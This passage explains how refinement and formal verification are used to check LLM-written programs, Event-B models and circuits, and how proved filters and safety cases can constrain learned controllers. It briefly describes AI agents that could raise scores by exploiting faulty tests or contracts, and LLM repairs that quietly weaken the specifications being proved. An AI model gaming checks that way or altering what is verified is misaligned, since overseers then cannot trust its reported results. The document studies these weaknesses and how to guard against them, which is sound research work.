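Step 2 would catch the faulty upper bound that GPT-4 and Copilot chose when they wrote the whole program at once. The tool would reject y = N because it requires N < N², which is false for N = 1/4. GPT-4 then receives the error message, with a counterexample if the prover found one, and tries again. After several failures, the tool goes back to the previous step and asks for a different law. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024) also describes this backtracking. Each request contains only the current specification and the failed attempts, since each specification can be refined separately.

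The loop in this example may not terminate, because computers round real numbers. If e is smaller than the gap between neighbouring stored numbers, x and y eventually become neighbours. The midpoint then rounds to one of them, and the loop can repeat forever. For such loops, LLM4PR has a law that adds a run-time check that the variant has changed. If it hasn't, the program stops with an error. Cai and colleagues also accept programs without a termination proof and call them partially correct, which is a weaker guarantee than Morgan's laws give.

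Researchers tested LLM4PR on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, 157 of which they could express as formal specifications. EvalPlus has the same tasks with more than 80 times as many tests on average.

| System | Input | Tasks | Passed HumanEval | Passed EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | English | 164 | 145 | 128 |
| GPT-4 | English and formal specification | 157 | 148 | 142 |
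| LLM4PR | Formal specification | 157 | 150 | 150 |

LLM4PR's programs passed the harder tests as often as the easy ones, which one would hope for from verified code. But much of the improvement over plain GPT-4 comes from the formal specification. With the same specifications, 142 programs passed EvalPlus without refinement and 150 passed with it.

Cai, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Automated program refinement*, turned this work into Refine4LLM, which can also learn new refinement laws. They report more robust code and less time spent on refinement and verification. According to the tool's website, *Refine4LLM*, the project began with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and used a GPT-4 Turbo preview from January 2024 for its experiments. The success rates depend on these models, which are now several generations old, although the loop of proposing and checking is the same for any language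 model.

### Filling in single statements

A person can also choose the program's structure and leave only the last steps to the language model. *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, by Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, takes this approach in WebCorC, the web version of CorC. The developer chooses the laws and invariants. The language model receives the precondition and postcondition of one unfinished statement and a list of the variables it may change, then writes assignments or method calls. It may not add loops, branches or new variables.

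On 57 specifications from earlier case studies, all four language models did better than CorC's existing search-based method, which handles only basic assignments and mathematical expressions. The best model, Claude, was correct on 46 of the 57 (80.70%). It failed on the other 11, so even steps this small still need to be checked.

### Event-B Agent

*Event-B Agent* gives the language model much more of the work. It starts from requirements in English and uses GPT-5 (August 2025 version) to assign them to refinement steps, write an Event-B model for each step, propose gluing invariants and repair what fails. ProB first searches for counterexamples within fixed limits, and then Rodin's provers try to discharge the proof obligations.

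One example searches an array f for the position j of its smallest value. The abstract model has only an event that stops with a correct j, and no loop. The refinement adds an index i that moves through the array. The gluing invariant is that, during the search, f(j) is the smallest of the first i values. For the array 7, 4, 9, 2 and i = 3, j must be 1, counting from 0.

One proof failed in this refinement. GPT-5 had turned the requirement that the search starts with i = 1 and j = 0 into an invariant that j = 0 whenever i = 1 during the search and the array is not empty. The event that skips a value raises i by 1, so if i were 0 beforehand, it would become 1, and nothing ensured that j was 0. The search never reaches i = 0, but the proof's assumptions did not rule this out. Event-B Agent added the guard i ≥ 1 to the event, and the proof succeeded.

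During such repairs, GPT-5 can edit the Event-B model only by choosing from a library of small changes, such as strengthening a guard. It chooses with the help of rules that the developers drew from their own experience of proving. After each change, the system replays all the proofs to find any that no longer hold.

The developers tested it on 27 systems averaging 182 proof obligations each. They compared it with GPT-5 followed by automatic provers, the commercial coding tool Cursor, and PAT-Agent, an earlier system that relies on model checking. They adapted PAT-Agent to Event-B for the comparison. A requirement counts as fulfilled if the Event-B model covers it and the provers discharge all the associated obligations.

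| Method | Obligations proved | Requirements covered | Requirements fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with provers | 89.20% | 92.50% | 68.96% |
| Cursor | 90.07% | 89.28% | 68.86% |
| PAT-Agent | 95.56% | 92.05% | 75.78% |
| Event-B Agent | 97.86% | 97.13% | 93.79% |

For each system, Event-B Agent took about 74 minutes and used 57 calls to GPT-5 and 1.7 million tokens. The systems include well-known examples collected by Abrial, so GPT-5's training data may have included published solutions. That would have helped all four methods, since they all used GPT-5.

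### A chain with unproved links

The provers discharged a smaller share of the obligations that connect one Event-B model to the next, 92.56% overall. The share fell with system complexity, from 100% for simple systems to 95.56% for medium ones and 82.13% for complex ones.

These obligations are few but important. In the array example, the provers establish that the search in the abstract model stops at the smallest value. The detailed model inherits this property only if its stopping event refines the abstract one. If that obligation stays open, the abstract proof does not rule out the detailed search stopping too early, at the wrong position. The open obligation may well be true, but we can conclude S₀ ⊑ S₂ from S₀ ⊑ S₁ and S₁ ⊑ S₂ only when both have been proved.

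The paper defines an Event-B model as correct by construction if it covers every requirement and all its proof obligations are discharged. On average, the results come close to this standard but do not meet it. The figure for fulfilled requirements also assumes that a requirement proved in one model still holds in all later ones. The developers acknowledge that when a refinement obligation fails, it is unclear which requirements it affects. Almost a fifth of these obligations remained open for complex systems, so the reported 93.73% for those systems is probably too high.

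The 97.13% coverage figure is closer to the share of requirements that GPT-5 labelled as formalised than to the share it formalised correctly. As GPT-5 wrote each Event-B model, it labelled the parts with the requirements they were supposed to represent, and the developers calculated coverage from these labels. They corrected wrongly formatted labels by hand for all the methods, but they report no separate review of whether each labelled formula means the same as the English requirement.

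### Hardware, one clock cycle at a time

In chip design, engineers usually check machine-written circuits by simulation. Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, cite a finding that, of the generated designs that pass every test in the RTLLM benchmark, 44.2% fail formal verification. Their system applies refinement laws instead. The language model fills in a template for each law, and the system changes the design only after the verifier Dafny has checked the obligations. If the system reaches a dead end, it backtracks.

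Morgan's laws did not suit circuits, which run indefinitely and update their registers all at once. For example, the updates a′ := b and b′ := a swap two registers, but an ordinary program would run the assignments in sequence and lose one of the values. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 26 new laws and derived 11 more from them. Their specifications also include a *during* condition, which must hold while the circuit runs.

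For a circuit that computes a greatest common divisor, the during condition is that the gcd of registers a and b never changes. The language model proposes an invariant, and Dafny checks that it holds after a reset and implies the during condition. The remaining task is to design a single clock cycle that preserves the invariant. Dijkstra's subtraction loop preserves it, but a circuit that never changes a or b does too. Li and colleagues left progress out of the specification to keep the example short, and proved separately that a quantity decreases until the registers are equal.

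In tests on three benchmarks, the system's designs passed about as often as those of agents that use simulation. Unlike those agents' designs, each comes with a proof that it meets its contract, so an agent can't raise its score by exploiting a faulty test, though it could still benefit from a faulty contract. The language model translates the English description into the contract. Automatic checks confirm that the contract is well formed, but the system relies on what Li and colleagues call a semantic judge to check that it matches the English, and this judge gives no proof.

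### Do small steps still help?

Most work on verified code skips refinement and has a language model write a whole function or proof at once. AutoVerus, for example, takes a finished Rust function and adds the invariants and other annotations that the verifier Verus needs. It samples several proofs, merges the parts that work and repairs the rest. *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 91% success rate for AutoVerus on VerusBench, a benchmark of single functions.

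Kodetzki and colleagues cite a comparison by Bursuc and colleagues of how well nine language models write programs from formal specifications. GPT-5 was best in two categories and Claude Opus 4.1 in the third. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) cites newer benchmarks, including AlgoVeri, which covers classical algorithms, and VeriContest, which draws on programming competitions.

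The 91% for AutoVerus is not comparable with the results for LLM4PR or Event-B Agent, because AutoVerus starts from finished code. Event-B Agent's developers compared results with and without refinement, using the same language model, tasks and provers, but their comparison covered Event-B models rather than programs.

As a rough calculation, suppose a program needs 11 refinement steps, like the integer square root, and a language model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would get the whole program right in about 31% of attempts, so it would need about three attempts, or 35 steps. If a prover checks each step, the model repeats only the failed ones and needs about 12 steps. At 99% accuracy, the difference almost disappears for an 11-step program, but a 200-step program would still take about 1,500 steps without these checks and 202 with them. The calculation exaggerates the benefit of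 checking each step, since a verifier for whole programs also shows which part failed, and mistakes are rarely independent. Still, it suggests that better language models make small steps unnecessary for short programs first.

Event-B Agent's results fit this pattern. The table shows the share of requirements fulfilled with and without planned refinements, using the same repair rules, with nine systems in each group:

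| | Simple | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without refinement | 95.83% | 88.63% | 75.48% |
| With refinement | 94.17% | 93.47% | 93.73% |

Refinement made no real difference for simple systems but a large one for complex systems. The open refinement obligations may make the last figure too high, but they probably don't account for the whole 18-point gap.

### Specifications that are easier to prove than they should be

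However small the refinement steps, someone has to decide whether the formal specification matches what was wanted. For LLM4PR, GPT-4 correctly translated 115 of the 157 HumanEval tasks into formal specifications, and Cai and colleagues checked all the translations by hand. Without that check, the tool could have produced programs that were proved to meet their specifications but solved the wrong problem.

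Some faulty specifications pass checks because they exclude nearly all behaviour. PAT-Agent's version of the array search set two variables to 3 and never changed the first, so the search could stop only if the smallest value was 3. For the array 7, 4, 9, 2, it would never stop, and a requirement about the result would hold only because there was no result. The model checker found no error. The nearly empty TLA+ specifications in *TLA+-Bench* failed in a similar way.

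Repairs can also weaken a specification. The first requirement for the array search was that it end with j as a valid position and f(j) as the smallest value. GPT-5's first invariant was roughly "if j has been found, then f(j) is the smallest value". An obligation failed because f(j) has no meaning when j is outside the array. The repair function, StrengthenInvariant, changed the invariant to "if j has been found and is a valid position, then f(j) is the smallest value". This can be proved, but it no longer requires j to be valid, so j = 99 would satisfy it for an array of four numbers. The weaker invariant did no harm, because the stopping event in the finished model still ensures that j is valid. A better repair would have put "j is a valid position" after "then".

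Other repairs add axioms, which need no proof. When a proof needs x = y but only f(x) = f(y) is known, one rule is to add, "if suitable", an axiom that f(x) = f(y) implies x = y. If f is an array, this is true only when no value occurs twice, so the proof would no longer cover the array 4, 4. ProB checks that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent axiom can still be false of the real system.

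Of Event-B Agent's successful repairs, 38% changed the Event-B model and another 19% changed both the model and the proof. Many of these changes were harmless, like the guard i ≥ 1. The developers argue that repairs are sound because the provers check every discharged obligation, but the provers check it against the axioms and invariants as they stand after the repair. A wrong guess can therefore change the statement being proved, so a person would at least need to review every axiom and invariant that a repair has changed. LLM4PR avoids this problem because GPT-4 cannot change the specification during the refinement, so a wrong guess only wastes time.

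## Could AI systems be built this way?

In LLM4PR, provers check the programs GPT-4 writes, but GPT-4 itself has no comparable proof. A language model is also a program, in the form of a *neural network*, which is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Its constants, called *weights*, come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Building such a program by refinement would require a specification, an order that determines when one version may replace another, and steps that respect this order.

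### A trained network against the three requirements

Suppose a network must decide whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. The postcondition would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixel values, and nobody knows such a formula. Developers have labelled examples instead. They could turn these into a formal specification ("for each of these 650 images, return this label"), but a program that stores the labels for those 650 images and answers "no" to everything else would meet it. Language has the same problem. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI Agents* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models optimise for likelihood rather than truth or logical consistency.

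The refinement order is also a problem when comparing two versions of a network directly, without a specification. A network like this one always terminates and gives one output for each input. If version S answers "yes" to some image, then "the answer is yes" is a postcondition that S guarantees for that image, so any T with S ⊑ T must guarantee it too. T must therefore agree with S on every image, including those that S gets wrong. If further training changes any answer, the new version does not refine the old one. Both could refine a more permissive specification, but there isn't one.

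Relative correctness seems to fit better, since it only requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. Training doesn't ensure even this. Suppose one version gets 100 of 10,000 images wrong and the next gets 90 wrong, including 30 that the old version got right. The new version is more accurate, but it isn't "more correct" in this sense.

Training measures the average error over many examples and adjusts the weights to lower it. If the errors on two images change from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.1, the average falls from 0.3 to 0.2, even though the error on the first image rose. Unlike a refinement law, a training step has no side condition to prevent this.

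Railway engineers face the same difficulty with their standards. In *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a talk for the International Union of Railways, Henon (2025) notes that each piece of railway software must match its detailed specification, but that, by design, nobody knows which algorithm a trained network uses. Henon considers it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to turn such a network into an algorithm that engineers can verify.

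### Proving the filter instead of the network

Every network meets the specification "output anything of the right type" without proof. In Event-B, this would be the action x :∈ S. If a proved filter then controls whether x takes effect, the safety of the whole system need not depend on how the network produced x.

Henon applies this to the question of whether the track ahead of a train is free. A network receives an image from a front camera and proposes a path. A safety controller without any machine learning then makes three calculations:

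1. It looks for rails along the proposed lines in the image from a second camera.
2. It checks that the lines could be parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, with curves and slopes that a railway allows.
3. It works out the distance to the end of the path.

*Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs in Vital Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2025) describes how the controller is being developed with the B method, but does not address certification. The network learned from only 650 images, taken from a train simulator game, and reached about 90% accuracy. That would be useless for preventing collisions on a line like Météor's. Here, though, the free distance is zero without a valid path, so a bad proposal should cause only an unnecessary stop.

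According to CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), safety relies solely on the controller. Safety does not depend on the network, but it does depend on physical assumptions as well as the controller. Henon's argument requires correct geometric formulas, correct code and reliable hardware, and every accepted path must be a free track. Henon claims that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. This seems too strong, since a low box between the rails could leave both rails in view. Henon presents the system as a proof of concept and expects the approach to work best for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

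### The motorway controller

The ABZ conference, which set the landing gear task in 2014, chose a motorway controller as its task for 2025. The controller is a network trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. It drives a simulated car that must not hit the others. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, verified a filter for the single-lane case. KeYmaera X is a prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion.

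They explain the method with a simpler car, which must keep its position p above 0 and can choose a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The filter accepts v only if p + T·v > 0. With p = 10 metres and T = 2 seconds, the car may reverse at any speed below 5 metres per second. The condition p > 0 is an invariant, so the car stays safe however long it drives.

On the motorway, the filter compares stopping positions. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and can reliably brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 30²/(2·5) = 90 metres to stop. The car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and might brake at 8 m/s², which would stop it in 25 metres. If the controller holds the car's speed and may not react again for a second, the car could travel another 30 metres before braking. The gap must therefore be more than 90 + 30 − 25 = 95 metres, plus the length of a car. Otherwise the controller has to brake.

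Prebet and colleagues first proved that a general controller avoids collisions. It may choose any acceleration that passes the check, and must brake if its choice fails. They then modelled the network's controller, which scores "brake", "idle" and "accelerate" and takes the action with the highest score, subject to the same check. If the scores are ignored, every step the second controller can take is one the first could take, so the second refines the first and also avoids collisions. The proof treats the scores as arbitrary numbers, so this result holds whatever the network has learned.

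In tests of the filter, the front car braked hard and the controlled car could use only its weakest guaranteed braking. All 1,000 runs began in states from which the controlled car could still avoid a crash.

| Controller | Crashes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Filter replaces an unsafe action with a fallback | 0% | 16.47 |
| Filter picks the highest-scoring safe action | 0% | 16.47 |

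The results in the first row are so bad partly because front cars rarely braked hard during training. The filters in this test were Python programs and did not use the verified code generation that the method also offers.

### Filters written in B and related languages

Vu (2025), in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, uses a B model as the filter for a motorway agent. *SimB*, ProB's documentation for a simulator of B models, describes how to connect the model and the agent. The developer writes a B model for the agent, links the agent's state to the model's variables, and passes information back to the model as the agent acts. The model determines which actions are safe. Vu tested the filter with simulations and statistics, which can reveal weaknesses in both the filter and the agent. Adding Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules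 that includes a formula for following distance, made the agent safer.

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues use the same formula in rules for abstract state machines. They warn that such a filter cannot always bring the car back to a safe state, for example if it observes the road too rarely or another car manoeuvres abruptly. The agent also sees only 200 metres ahead. With guaranteed braking of 3 m/s², a car travelling at 40 m/s would need about 267 metres to stop, so it could notice a stationary car too late.

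One of their rules for several lanes also fails to account for cars coming up from behind. If the distance is unsafe and the lane to the right is free, the filter changes lanes instead of braking. The rule treats the lane as free if the car would see no vehicle in front of it there. A proof that the program follows this rule would therefore not show that the lane change is safe. Bombarda and colleagues leave more complex cases with several lanes to future work.

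Another entry, *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, describes a model checker that runs while the car drives and keeps the search short by looking only as far ahead as the next check. However, a car that won't collide before the next check can already be too close to stop in time, so the checked property has to exclude such states too. Prebet and colleagues' invariant does this by comparing stopping positions.

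### Compiling a network in steps that preserve its meaning

Refinement fits the task of compiling a finished network to run on a chip much better, because the network itself can serve as the specification. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (Absar, 2026) compares compilation with refinement. MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers, and several chip makers use it to compile AI models. The most abstract version of a network might contain the instruction "multiply these matrices", which leaves open the order of the loops and the layout in memory. One step splits the loops into smaller blocks, another chooses where to store the numbers, and later steps produce machine instructions. If each step is a refinement, the machine code refines the original network by transitivity.

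Rounding makes some plausible refinement steps wrong. Some networks use an eight-bit number format with only four significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, this format can store only even numbers, and it rounds 17 down to 16. So (16 + 1) + 1 gives 16, while 16 + (1 + 1) gives 18. A compiler that reorders the sum changes the result, so the new program is not a refinement of the old one. Absar proposes explicitly weakening the contract to permit reordering, so that either result is allowed.

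MLIR is structured like a refinement calculus but lacks the proofs. Absar explains that its equivalents of proof obligations exist only as C++ code and tests. The seL4 team's proof that a compiled kernel matches its C code suggests a way to verify compilation more rigorously. But even a perfect compilation would preserve a network's errors, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

### Networks with a guarantee of their own

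Some networks have a narrow property by design. Suppose a warning level must never fall as the speed x rises. It is enough to use no negative weights and only nonlinear functions that never decrease. For example,

2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 3x − 6)

gives 2 for x = 2 and 7 for x = 3. Each layer preserves the property, so it holds for a network of any size and survives any training that keeps the weights from becoming negative. It is also a weak property, since a network that always returns 0 has it.

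Another property is that small changes to an image do not change its label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a network classify many noisy copies of a photograph and took the most frequent answer. They used the share of copies that agreed to calculate how far the photograph could change without changing the answer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the answer was correct and certified for 49% of images against changes equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by half its range. The method works on large networks, but its guarantee covers only very small changes. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because it relies on a sample of noisy copies.

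A tool can also try to prove a more useful property of a finished network. Prebet and colleagues did this for the motorway, using the condition from their filter as the specification. For their first network, the tool found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs in 3.6 hours. They then trained a second network with many more emergency stops. They made it much smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, because proof time grows exponentially with network size. If each of the 32 neurons can be on or off, there are up to 4.3 billion combinations, although a good tool can rule out many of them at once.

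The second network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front, but the tool still found 11,059 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations based on these regions produced 4,852 crashes with an ordinary front car and 8,713 with a braking one. So training had greatly improved the average result without coming close to guaranteeing safety, even for a network with 32 neurons.

### Proposals for larger systems

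In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry list what researchers would need to verify systems with learned components: models of the environment, formal specifications, models of the learned components, faster verification and correct-by-construction methods. They address the pedestrian problem by specifying how the whole car must behave, such as keeping a minimum distance from other objects, and then deriving what the camera software must provide.

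The more ambitious *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI run only with a proof that it meets human requirements. Humans would not have to understand the proof, because a small program could check it even if only a very capable AI could find it. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that AI will learn to extract the algorithm inside a trained network and rewrite it as ordinary code that a prover could verify. Henon doubts that this kind of translation is possible, and it remains the least tested part of the proposal.

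*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, combines these ideas in a general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that others can check. The motorway proof has the same three parts on a small scale. Its world model is the equations of motion and the limits on acceleration, its specification requires a gap of at least one car length, and its verifier is KeYmaera X.

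The British research agency ARIA started the £59 million programme Safeguarded AI to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's central idea was a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that helps people model a particular domain and uses the model to check what other AI systems propose to do there.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that nobody can specify harm. A collision on one lane is easy to define, but there is no similar formula for harmful medical advice. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification need not contain all human values, and that developers can begin with narrow tasks and cautious limits. For an electricity grid, developers could require the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. This reply is reasonable for grids, though a frequency limit alone would allow a controller to cut off a hospital. The reply is much less helpful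 for a general-purpose assistant, because users may ask it about anything.

Critics also doubt that anyone can build an adequate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof about the physical world needs far more detailed models and measurements than we have, or are likely to get soon. Proponents answer that a model can be cautious without being exact. The motorway proof supports them, because it allows for any acceleration within the other car's limits and so doesn't have to predict what the driver will do.

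Another reply is that a monitor can detect when the world departs from the model and switch to a safe fallback, but in the motorway study such a monitor would have kept the car in its fallback mode most of the time. Prebet and colleagues had planned to rely on the filter only where the environment behaved as modelled. The simulator differed so much from its own written specification that this would have switched the filter off in most states, so they relaxed the condition. In the simulator's default setting, for example, "brake" only lowers a target speed by one level, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 responds by accelerating to 15.

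In 221 of the simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof had ruled out. This happened because the simulator calculated motion in steps that were too coarse, and the collisions disappeared with finer steps. A real road can differ from its model in far more ways than a simulator with public source code can.

Finally, someone can attack things the proof doesn't cover, for example by altering a sensor or bribing an operator. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only approved programs and destroys its secret keys if someone tampers with it. As with the Mondex cards, better hardware makes a proof's assumptions more likely to hold, but the proof still depends on them.

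### Evidence before each stage of training

In a weaker version of the idea, developers provide evidence at each stage instead of a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers training frontier models must provide a safety case before moving to the next stage. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railway engineers already write them, and Henon's chain of properties could form part of one.

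This resembles refinement. Developers must justify each stage before they build on it, which helps them find mistakes just as it does in refinement, and they must record their assumptions and reasons.

AI development lacks a transitive relation like ⊑ that carries guarantees forward. Evidence that a model was safe after one stage of training doesn't show that it is safe after the next, because the weights have changed and any tested behaviour may have changed too. AI development also lacks a law of monotonicity, so a model that is safe in conversation may be unsafe once developers connect it to a bank account.

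The evidence is also weaker. People have to judge whether a system is "safe enough", and they can be wrong, as when three experts accepted a contradictory model of train software. As with the platform doors, trials without a failure, such as the 1,000 that the second motorway network passed, cannot rule out rare failures, and they cover only situations like those tested.

A safety case can include proofs where they exist. Proofs about filters are especially useful because they don't rely on any assumptions about the network. If developers retrain the motorway network, they have to repeat every test of it, but the proof of the filter still holds.
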